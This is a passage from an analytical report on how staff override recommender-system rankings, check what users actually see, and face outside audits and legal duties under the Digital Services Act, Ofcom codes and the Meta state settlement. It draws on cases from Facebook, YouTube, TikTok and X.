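An override can also be a mistake, and the people it hurts are harder to find. A viewer never learns about a video that a demotion pushed to position 300, and its creator sees only that the audience is smaller.

Facebook's 2018 change was partly a mistake of this kind. Zuckerberg was willing to let time spent fall for something he believed was better for users, but the company had about a month to turn that belief into ranking weights. Publishers bore much of the harm. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore showing that, between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local community forums. Other events may account for some of these losses. Still, many users thought their feeds had got worse, so it is hard to say what benefit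 offset the publishers' losses.

Such losses also invite suspicion about motives. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He was not a neutral witness, and the traffic figures can't prove his claim. But a company will struggle to refute such a claim if it hasn't written down which harm it is trying to reduce and how it will measure the reduction.

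Overrides are especially at risk of reflecting staff taste when the material is emotional. In the debate over the angry reaction, one Facebook employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Anger also isn't spread evenly across the political spectrum. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions on Facebook as anyone else. A penalty on anger would therefore fall heavily on one outlet, even if it weren't based on politics. Giving anger a weight of zero is easier to defend, because it stops rewarding angry posts without punishing them.

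Staff may also misread what users mean. Metz reports that people in Myanmar considered it insulting to react "haha" to a post that wasn't meant to be funny. If a company raised the weight of "haha" everywhere because its American staff associated it with jokes, it would promote mockery in Myanmar.

The same evidence may support an override for one purpose but not for another. During the 2020 American election, researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that this substantially reduced what people saw from untrustworthy sources, but also cut the share of political content by nearly 20% and lowered clicks and reactions. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports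 no substantive effect on polarisation. An executive who removed reshares to limit untrustworthy sources would have succeeded, but one who wanted to make politics less hostile would have reduced speakers' audiences with no benefit that the researchers could detect.

At the invented service, a session reviewer might be tired of videos of street quarrels and want to demote them all. Some show people fighting for the camera, but others might show a tenant confronting a landlord who has cut off the heating. The reviewer should have to name the harm, produce evidence from viewers as well as colleagues, and say whether the same rule would apply to people they sympathise with. If the only evidence is unease, a short hold is usually enough. In the earlier example, a tester's warning raised the chance of serious harm to 17%, so permanently blocking every change that drew such a warning would stop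 about five harmless changes for every harmful one.

### The decision on policy B

The owner decides not to launch B in its present form, because the evidence against it is stronger than unease. The product head proposes raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 points, which would put the measured rise of 0.4 within it. The owner refuses, because other teams would learn that they could renegotiate a limit after breaking it. B would fail the revised limit anyway, because the survey's interval extends to 0.68 points.

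The owner allows more work on B because the survey may have exaggerated the harm. Analysts will send extra reminders to a random part of each survey group to check whether unhappy users on B were quicker to answer. They will also break down the bad experiences by type and age. The engineers will try a version that does not lengthen the sessions of the heaviest viewers. That version will probably lose most of the gain in watch time, so the product head will need another reason to want it.

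The owner records that the decision would be reversed if a new survey's whole confidence interval lies below 0.2 points and no other guardrail is broken. The product head adds a prediction that the revised version will pass.

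## Carrying out an override and checking its effects

While the engineers rework policy B, policy A keeps running, but it also has a fault. The session reviewers noticed that it often recommends staged street quarrels late at night. These make up 10% of its recommendations after midnight, and viewers are unusually likely to say the next day that they would rather have skipped them. The owner decides to cut the share to 4%. Staff now have to choose how to do this and check what people actually see, because the quarrels may keep appearing after someone changes the setting.

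### Means of override

Staff can intervene at several points in the ranking pipeline. The table lists the main ways to do so, roughly from mildest to most forceful.

| Means | Where it acts | Speed | Precision | Undoing it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a weight | Scoring | Minutes | Low, since it affects every video | Easy | Reorders unrelated videos |
| Demotion | After scoring | Minutes, if a model can already spot the videos | As good as that model | Easy | Wrongly demoted creators lose viewers without knowing why |
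| Frequency cap | Re-ranking | Days to build, minutes to switch on | Good for repetition | Easy | Similar videos fill the gaps |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Candidate gathering or filters | Minutes to hours | One video or a whole category | Easy, but creators don't regain lost viewers | People still arrive by search and links |
| Non-personalised feed | Replaces scoring | Minutes, if it already exists | None | Easy | Less relevant videos, and an advantage for frequent posters |
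| Frozen retraining | Model training | Immediate | None | Harder as the model ages | Poor predictions for new videos and new tastes |
| Rollback | The whole policy | Minutes to a day | None | Possible while both versions still work | Removes every later fix, including safety fixes |

Raising the penalty for "not interested" would push down staged quarrels along with everything else that some viewers dismiss. A frequency cap is better suited to harm from repetition, because it lets a viewer see one quarrel but not five in a row. Freezing retraining stops the models from learning from new behaviour, but they keep what they have already learned, so it works best alongside another measure. A non-personalised feed, which European law requires the largest services to offer as an option, avoids predictions altogether, but it would be an extreme response to one kind of video.

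### Why a demotion can be too weak

The staff first try halving the score of every video that a classification model labels as a staged quarrel. Suppose the median candidate scores 0.20 and a popular quarrel scores 0.60. After the demotion, the quarrel scores 0.30, still 50% above the median. To push it below the median, the service would have to cut its original score by more than two-thirds.

A viewer may still see the demoted quarrel video, depending on how the other available videos score. If the feed has room for 20 videos and the twentieth scores 0.50, the quarrel video drops out. For someone who watches in a language with fewer videos, the twentieth might score only 0.25, and the quarrel video would stay in. The same setting can therefore protect most users but not a minority.

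Facebook used a more graduated method during the 2020 American election. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, explains that proportional demotion lowers a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the system's confidence that the post breaks a rule. If this applies directly to the score, a post that starts at m times the median falls below it only when:

confidence > 1 − 1/m

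Demoting a post that scores three times the median to below the median takes a confidence above 67%, and one at ten times the median takes more than 90%. Jackson reports that internal messages suggested the method was highly effective, but that catching most of the harmful posts meant acting on uncertain predictions. If a confidence of 5% is accurate, 19 of every 20 posts demoted at that level are harmless, though each loses only 5% of its score.

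Mild penalties can also combine into a heavy one. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code that X published in 2025, before its current release. By default, that code multiplied the score of a post from an account the viewer did not follow by 0.75, and also multiplied the score of any reply by 0.75. A reply from such an account therefore kept about 56% of its score, unless X used other values in production. If another team then halved the score of these replies, each would keep about 28%, a heavier penalty than either team had chosen.

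### How an optimiser can undo an override

A demotion that works at first can stop working when other settings change. Suppose the service scores each video by the probability that the viewer finishes it, plus a weight times the probability that they comment. A cooking lesson has a 0.40 chance of a finish and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while a staged quarrel has chances of 0.55 and 0.10. With a comment weight of 1, the lesson scores 0.41 and the quarrel 0.65. The demotion halves the quarrel's score to 0.325, so the lesson ranks higher.

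The optimiser then tries other comment weights to increase watch time. At any weight above about 3.1, the quarrel ranks first again, and at 5 it scores 0.525 to the lesson's 0.45. If quarrels keep people watching, the optimiser will favour the higher weight. The demotion will still be set to one-half, so checking that setting won't reveal that the quarrel is back on top.

The override can also fail without a change in weights. The policy may fill the gaps with arguments in car parks that the classifier doesn't recognise, or creators may learn to disguise their quarrels. A frequency cap still works when scoring changes, because it counts videos instead of lowering their scores, but it depends on the same classifier. A more lasting remedy is to constrain the optimiser to limit exposure to staged quarrels, so that it must reject settings that bring them back.

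To detect these failures, the service should measure exposure. Each week, people can label a random sample of the videos recommended after midnight. The classifier that applies the demotion shouldn't do this counting, because any quarrel that it misses would escape both the demotion and the count. A small random group of users should stay without the override for comparison. The results might look like this:

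| Situation | Quarrels without the override | Quarrels with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10% | 4% | 60% |
| Week 8, after the optimiser has adapted | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| Week 8, if quarrels have gone out of fashion | 4% | 4% | None |

In the last case, exposure is on target for reasons other than the override. With 2,000 labelled videos from each group, the margin of error on a share of 4% is about 0.9 percentage points, so a return to 8% would be obvious. Sharing models between the groups can make this comparison less reliable, as in an A/B test, so each group needs its own models and settings.

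If the harm is grave, it would be hard to justify leaving a comparison group unprotected. The service would then have to compare exposure before and after the override, and accept that trends or the season might explain part of the change.

### A sleep reminder that raised night-time viewing

A large experiment in China shows that an intervention's result can differ greatly from its purpose. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

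The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the treated group and 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control users. Night-time use in the treated group was 14.75% higher during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

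Night-time use rose by an estimated 93% among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. This probably overstates the change in their own habits, because the baseline is an average that includes people who never opened the app at night, whereas anyone who received a boosted reminder was using it then. But even the 14.75% is striking, since the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed.

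Luo and colleagues think the recommendation policy learned about its users from the reminders. Before the campaign, the policy showed some people few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they might like them. The boost put a celebrity in their feeds and they responded. The models learned from the response and kept what they had learned after the boost ended.

Later recommendations were consistent with this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and books' share was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos tended to gain the most. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

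The experiment gives strong evidence that the campaign raised viewing, but weaker evidence of why. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the following weeks, much less than the share of games did. The researchers expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had seen a moderate number of them. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A few late nights could also have started a habit in some viewers, although that alone would not easily explain the changed mix of recommendations.

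The study shows why staff should track the outcome they care about as well as whether the intervention was delivered. Someone who checked only whether the reminders reached people would have called the campaign a success. A service could also try leaving responses to such a campaign out of its training data, so that they don't lead the models to recommend more entertainment. The study did not test demotion or measure users' wellbeing, so it does not show that reducing staged quarrels would backfire.

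### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would apply to less than 1% of the content on YouTube, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed on YouTube and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

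By December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. It reported that Americans were spending an average of 70% less time watching this content when it was recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with the level in January, when YouTube first acted.

This figure measures exposure, which is better evidence than a list of changed settings. But it compares two periods without a control group, and YouTube doesn't explain in its note how it identified the videos it counted. The figure also covers only one route to those videos. Suppose these recommendations accounted for half of all borderline viewing. A 70% fall would cut the total by 35% if nothing else changed, but by only 25% if viewing through other routes rose by a fifth. Reducing recommendations may have been worthwhile in either case, since people who search for a video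 have at least chosen to look for it.

### Facebook's break-glass measures

For the 2020 election, Facebook prepared break-glass measures, emergency restrictions that it could switch on in a crisis. A leaked draft memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, published by Just Security (2023), counts 63 of them and gives dates for 12. These are some of the twelve:

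| Measure | Start | End | Restart | Second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote likely incitement to violence in proportion to confidence | 26 October | 3 December | After 6 January | 25 January |
| Demote people who repeatedly shared misinformation | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Stop boosting posts from groups that Facebook would not recommend | 20 October | 7 December | After 6 January | 5 April |
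| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
| Exclude groups less than 21 days old from recommendations | 4 October | Never | | |

According to the memo, Facebook's measures of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December. The company set 8 December as its target for lifting the restrictions, and lifted at least 34 after that date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet that gives a lower figure, as many as 22 at some point after the election.

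Facebook reduced several measures in steps, which gives staff a chance to notice problems before a restriction is fully lifted. On 8 December, an employee noted that three others had stopped early because of an "execution error", including a freeze on comments in groups with high rates of hateful and violent speech. The company left them off, partly because it thought the error was unlikely to be obvious.

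The return of incitement to normal levels was weaker evidence for lifting the restrictions than it might seem. Incitement could have fallen because the danger had passed or because the restrictions were holding it down. Lifting them for a few users first would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but only partly, because people organising in groups affect each other.

The measure that stayed on also had limits. On 5 November, Facebook removed the first large "Stop the Steal" group, whose members claimed the election had been stolen. According to the memo, the groups that replaced it quickly became the fastest-growing on Facebook, although the company was already excluding new groups from recommendations. People presumably found many of them through invitations and links.

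The former employee Frances Haugen alleged that Facebook lifted the restrictions to put growth before safety. The memo gave more weight to the company's fear of angering Republican politicians. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president for integrity, wrote that the company had turned some measures off gradually as warning signals subsided and had left many in place until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one part of its plan, and said responsibility lay with those who broke the law and those who incited them.

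The dates fit Rosen's description, but Facebook had lifted several relevant measures about a month before the attack. The dates can't show whether keeping those measures would have made any difference.

Emergency changes can also confuse research. Jackson describes a 2024 letter in which five social scientists objected that a study of Facebook's feed during the election had not accounted for such changes. The research team stood by its results. A dated list of every emergency change would have made the dispute easier to settle.

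### Ofcom's crisis protocol

Measure ICU C15 in Ofcom's draft codes of June 2026, which were not in force, would have companies prepare for such decisions. It covers large services at medium risk of terrorism, hate, harassment or foreign interference, and services of any size at high risk of one of these. The draft codes define a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the United Kingdom and is highly likely to have resulted from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal content on the service.

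The provider should write an internal protocol that lists the indicators of a crisis and explains how staff will monitor and update them. The protocol should also name a response team with sufficiently senior members from the relevant departments, and describe the measures the team can use and how it will deploy them quickly.

When the crisis ends or 90 days after it began, whichever comes first, the provider should record its key decisions and assess whether the protocol still works. It should then correct any faults, but it does not have to publish the protocol or the analysis.

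ICU C15 would not have covered an American election, but Facebook's dates show how the deadline would work. If the crisis had begun on election day, 3 November 2020, the analysis would have been due by 1 February 2021. If Facebook had declared the crisis over on 8 December, the analysis would have been due that day, four weeks before the attack. Honest reviewers might then have questioned whether the danger was over. ICU C15 doesn't specify when a provider may lift its emergency measures, so a careful company would add conditions for lifting them to its protocol.

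### What X's 2026 code leaves people to adjust

Overrides are easier to design when people can see the rules they want to change. X says its 2026 system has eliminated hand-engineered features and "most heuristics", or rules of thumb. Staff therefore can't weaken a hand-written signal for, say, posts that attract angry replies, because the ranking network has no separate setting for it.

Staff can still adjust the weights on predicted actions, the filters, and how much the system lowers the ranking of repeated posts by one author or posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Separate models detect spam and breaches of X's policies. Staff can also change the training data, but the effect is slower and harder to predict.

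On X, a frequency cap has to be applied after the network scores the posts. X designed the network to score each candidate independently, so that a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. A post's score therefore doesn't drop when the batch contains four others on the same theme. X already uses a later step to limit repeated authors.

Removing a written rule may not remove its effect. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other users. The 2025 code no longer applied those boosts, but the ranking model still received the author's verification status. If the old boost had brought these authors extra engagement, a model trained on that engagement could have learned to favour them. The published code isn't enough to determine whether it did. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm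 Published*, similarly considers the 2026 release less transparent than it first appears, because a model now controls the selection.

An engineer could also change an old setting that no longer has any effect. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in parts of the 2025 code that the running feed no longer used. Measuring exposure would reveal such an error within days.

### The override record

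Staged quarrels make up 10% of the invented service's late-night feed. Its classifier detects 80% of them, so detected quarrels are 8% of the feed and missed ones are 2%. The service chooses a frequency cap that limits detected quarrels to one in every 50 recommendations, counted across sessions. This would reduce detected quarrels to 2% of the feed, leaving 4% in total with the missed ones. More missed quarrels might take the freed places, which is another reason for people to label a sample.

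The owner enters the override in a list that all teams can see:

| Entry | Record for the cap on staged quarrels |
|---|---|
| Owner | The owner of the launch decision, by name, with a deputy |
| Reason | Viewers disproportionately wish they had skipped these videos, and reviewers found runs of them late at night |
| Action | At most one detected staged quarrel in every 50 videos recommended after midnight |
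| Expected effect | Exposure falls from 10% to 4% within two weeks, with no rise in similar videos |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the start |
| Test for removal | Lift the cap for a random 1% of users for four weeks, and remove it if the confidence interval for their exposure lies wholly below 5% |

The test for removing the cap requires a model trained without data from capped users. Otherwise, the uncapped 1% of users might see few quarrels only because the model learned from feeds that contained few of them.

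Someone must review the evidence again by the expiry date. If nobody does, whether the override ends should depend on the harm. A cap on irritating videos can end, but a restriction on videos that encourage self-harm should stay on until a named person signs its removal, so that a missed review doesn't lead the system to recommend them again.

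## Outside audits and legal duties

The invented service now has a record of its launches, a list of its overrides and a survey that its ranking engineers can't influence. But its own staff keep all three, so users would have no way of knowing if a new chief executive scrapped the survey or raised a limit after a bad result. Outsiders can make this harder by requiring the service to assess harm, admit auditors, open its data to researchers or, after a lawsuit, change its product.

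### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose the invented service is one of them.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems influence those risks. They must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

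The Act doesn't define a critical impact, so the company makes the first judgement. Policy B is better read as new functionality, because the risk comes from which videos people receive. The product head could argue that it isn't, since users would see the same app and buttons. The service could avoid that argument by deciding in advance that every change on the full launch route needs a fresh assessment.

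Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and its examples include testing and adapting recommender systems. The requirement that measures be effective matters most here, because a break reminder that almost no teenager switches on might satisfy a duty to offer a tool but not a duty to reduce harm.

Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to set out its response and must explain why it isn't following any recommendation it rejects. Article 42 gives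 the company three months from receiving the audit to publish the report and its own risk assessment, though it may remove confidential material.

Article 38 requires each recommender to have at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. This version doesn't have to be healthier for users. For example, a list of the videos that the whole country watched longest would qualify, even if it were full of staged quarrels. It also doesn't have to be the default, so most people may never try it.

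Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations. Its head reports directly to the management body, which must approve their removal. At the invented service, this person could warn the board that policy B had broken a guardrail, but the Act doesn't give them the power to stop the launch.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. It also lets approved researchers obtain data to study systemic risks. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

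### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms. Before it can fine a company, it issues preliminary findings that explain what it accuses the company of and why. The company may then read the case file and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental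 controls required too much time and skill from parents.

How often people open an app is an awkward indicator, because a rise would normally appear as good news on an engagement dashboard. The invented service monitors night-time viewing but treats daily returns as a success. To meet the Commission's criticism, it would have to find out which people return often because they like the service and which because they can't leave it alone. It could ask a sample of those who open the app 30 times a day whether they would rather open it less.

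TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*.

The July findings on Facebook and Instagram were similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night, and disregarded how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta's spokesperson said the findings "don't accurately take into account the significant steps we've taken to protect teens", according to a CNBC report relayed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's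 *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026).

On 6 November the Commission issued a preliminary view that TikTok's main feed, For You, can repeatedly show people videos about sadness, isolation or body image, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. TikTok already had measures to vary its recommendations and a "not interested" button, but the Commission thought neither reduced the repetition enough. It said the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less of something. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

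Under the scoring formula, a user's viewing can outweigh their taps on "not interested". Suppose a service gives a finished video a weight of 1 and a tap on "not interested" a weight of −10. Someone finishes four in five of the weight-loss videos they see and taps the button on one in 25. Leaving likes aside, such a video scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, the same as the cooking lesson in the first example. The score counts the user's requests for fewer weight-loss videos, but the policy keeps recommending them because the user keeps watching.

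According to StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, a Romanian account of the November announcement, the Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Dropping viewing time, the signal most easily confused with temptation, is the most radical of these. But Narayanan reported that TikTok's users engage with only a little over 5% of the videos it recommends. Without viewing time, the policy would learn little from the rest, and people who like and comment a lot would have more influence over everyone's feed. TikTok could test a smaller change first, such as ignoring viewing time on any subject the user has asked to see less of.

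The Commission's announcements leave out much that an engineer would want to know. The July release mentions night-time use but gives no figure, and it doesn't say how large a reduction would make a break reminder effective. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises questions about the legality and function of the findings against Meta. Companies that have seen the file know more than the public, but other services trying to follow the law have only the press release.

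The process is also slow, and a feed can go through thousands of ranking changes while a case is open. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission opened its TikTok case on 19 February 2024, so it took almost two years to reach the first findings about addictive design. The Meta case took nearly 26 months. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the Commission was still investigating addictive design on Facebook and Instagram in early December 2026.

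### The Meta consent judgment

American states instead sued Meta, which settled, without admitting wrongdoing, in the second week of the trial in Oakland, California. On 26 August 2026, the California Attorney General described the settlement as subject to court approval. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the final judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

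Sources differ on the number of parties. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, give 47 states, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives 51 attorneys general. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, counts four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories, for a total of 52. MLex mentions only 27 attorneys general in connection with the judgment, perhaps because the others had no case before that court.

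*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Meta guaranteed $12 billion. It will owe roughly $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent restrictions and take on comparable payments. The restrictions could come through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. If both conditions are met, Meta must also lengthen its night-time block for teenagers and tighten their daily limit.

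This condition addresses the risk that teenagers will switch to rival apps, and Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube in its announcement to adopt the same measures. But it also makes the strongest protections depend on companies that didn't sign. A new competitor could also stop the condition from being met if it had at least five million teenage users who spent 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

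The settlement's main term on recommendations requires Meta to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and show prompts meant to curb excessive use. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, thought it relied too much on parents and did too little about default algorithms that keep children on the platforms. Jain's criticism seems fair, because an optional chronological feed leaves the default policy and its targets in place.

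An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers and others consider this key to the settlement, although nobody thinks it is perfect. New Mexico, which sued separately, did not get comparable enforcement terms in the court order it won earlier that month. Tech Policy Press reported that the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

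The settlement's auditor and the yearly audit under European law have different strengths:

| | Digital Services Act | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, who must agree |
| What the auditor can see | Relevant data and premises, with answers to questions | Staff, systems, raw data, internal documents and communications |
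| Who can read the results | The public, after the company removes confidential material | The state committee |
| What follows a bad result | The company must respond within a month and justify any recommendation it rejects | Meta must draw up a plan to correct a material weakness; other recommendations are not binding |

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent checking of Meta's statements, but he told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on what the states tell them about matters such as how often strangers contact teenagers, instead of judging the figures themselves.

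### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who reads only the documents that a company has prepared will learn mostly how well it prepares documents. At the invented service, an auditor could ask for the following:

| Request | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| A list of every A/B test, including abandoned ones | Whether tests that found harm are missing from the risk assessment |
| The guardrail limits, with the dates on which staff set them | Whether anyone relaxed a limit after seeing a result |
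| Survey answers and the list of people invited | Whether the rise from 4.0% to 4.4% is correct, and who didn't answer |
| Night-time viewing and daily app openings, by age | Whether the company looked at signs of compulsive use |
| The override list and the weekly exposure samples | Whether staged quarrels really fell to 4% of late-night recommendations |
| The bonus terms of product heads | Who gains when a change launches |
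| Earlier drafts of evidence packs | Which figures someone removed, and why |

The auditor should choose which cases to examine. Suppose the service made 2,000 ranking changes in a year and launched 40 of them despite a failed guardrail. A product head who picks ten examples to show could leave out all 40. If the auditor instead draws 100 changes at random, there is an 87% chance that the sample will include at least one of them.

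Some claims can be tested only with an experiment. For example, the service might report that after people tap "not interested" on weight-loss videos, those videos fall from 30% of their feed to 24%. This drop doesn't by itself show that the button works, because people tend to tap it when their feed has unusually many of these videos, and the share might have fallen anyway.

To test this, the auditor could run pairs of test accounts that watch the same number of weight-loss videos. One account in each pair then taps "not interested" several times. Both accounts keep finishing any weight-loss video that appears, because the disputed case is a user who asks for less of something and still watches it. If the share falls to 24% in the accounts that used the button and 25% in the others, the button accounts for only one percentage point of the six-point drop.

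The auditor should also try to file a complaint. The Commission said that reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram had usually taken 11 to 20 clicks, according to TechCentral.ie. Meta has promised to reduce this to two and has four months to do it. When reporting takes so many clicks, a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that a feed was safe. Complaints may jump after the process is shortened even if harm has not increased, so the auditor would need survey results or labelled samples to interpret the change.

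### Publishing weights and targets

An audit lets a few people see inside a company. In their report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring and colleagues propose that companies also publish their ranking weights, the metrics they use to judge long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

Publishing the weights would let outsiders notice a formula that gives a reply many times the weight of a like. But weights are easy to misread on their own. A weight of 10 on an action with a probability of 1% adds only 0.1 to a score, while a weight of 1 on an action with a probability of 50% adds 0.5. A company could make the published weights more useful by also publishing how much each action contributes to the scores of the posts people actually see, though it would have to update both often.

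Companies can object that spammers and creators would exploit published weights. This risk is real for the signals that detect spam, which a company could keep private. The objection is less convincing for likes, comments and watch time, because professional creators already adapt to the ranking. Keeping those weights secret mainly disadvantages researchers and occasional creators, who have less time than professionals to experiment.

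Disclosure of how a company measures long-term value might reveal that it has no such measure, or that it is using retention under another name. Journalists could ask why the measure excludes sleep or regret. An auditor would still need to check whether the company acts on the measure, because publication wouldn't show that.

Publishing the metrics used to judge product teams would probably reveal the most for the least risk. Spammers gain little from knowing that the product head's bonus depends on a 5% rise in watch time, but a regulator would see why that person might resist a guardrail. The main danger is that the company would publish respectable goals but promote people for meeting different ones. An auditor could check for this by comparing the published metrics with a sample of performance reviews and bonus decisions.

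### Paperwork, outcomes and the auditor's fee

Outside oversight can document a harm without stopping it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission made preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the Commission's view that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta may still reply, and the case concerns advertisements, not recommendations. But the Digital Services Act also required yearly audits in those years, so if the Commission is right, the assessments and audits were not enough to reduce the risk.

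Arturo Béjar wants the law to include what he calls "effectiveness obligations", with harm measured independently and from young people's own experience. Most of the duties above lack such obligations. Under the British measure ICU E1, for example, a service records how a new ranking affects exposure to illegal content, but the measure does not limit that exposure.

A duty to achieve a result is harder to write than a duty to keep a record. Suppose a regulator required the invented service to keep bad experiences below 4% of users a week. A war might raise the figure even if the policy hadn't changed, and a vaguer survey question might lower it without making users better off. The regulator would do better to choose the survey questions itself and require the service to compare its users with a holdout.

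European law bars audit fees that depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor and can choose another the next year. An auditor with several large platforms as clients therefore has some reason to write "positive with comments" where an auditor without such clients would write "negative". Requiring the states to approve the choice, as the Meta settlement does, reduces the company's control. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all large platforms pay into. Newly assigned auditors would need time to learn how a service works, so assignments might last three years instead of one.

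### Speech, privacy and age checks

Rules about recommendations also affect what people can say and find. The Commission's November examples include videos about sadness, isolation and mental health. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may be looking for those videos, and the people who make them may depend on recommendations to reach viewers. A company afraid of a fine could demote the whole subject, since that would be much easier than telling a harmful sequence from a helpful one.

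Duties about how a policy works create less of this danger than duties that name subjects. A duty to make the "not interested" button effective, for instance, leaves the choice of subject to the viewer. Limits on repetition fall in between, because they leave every video available but still require a classifier to decide which videos belong to a sensitive category.

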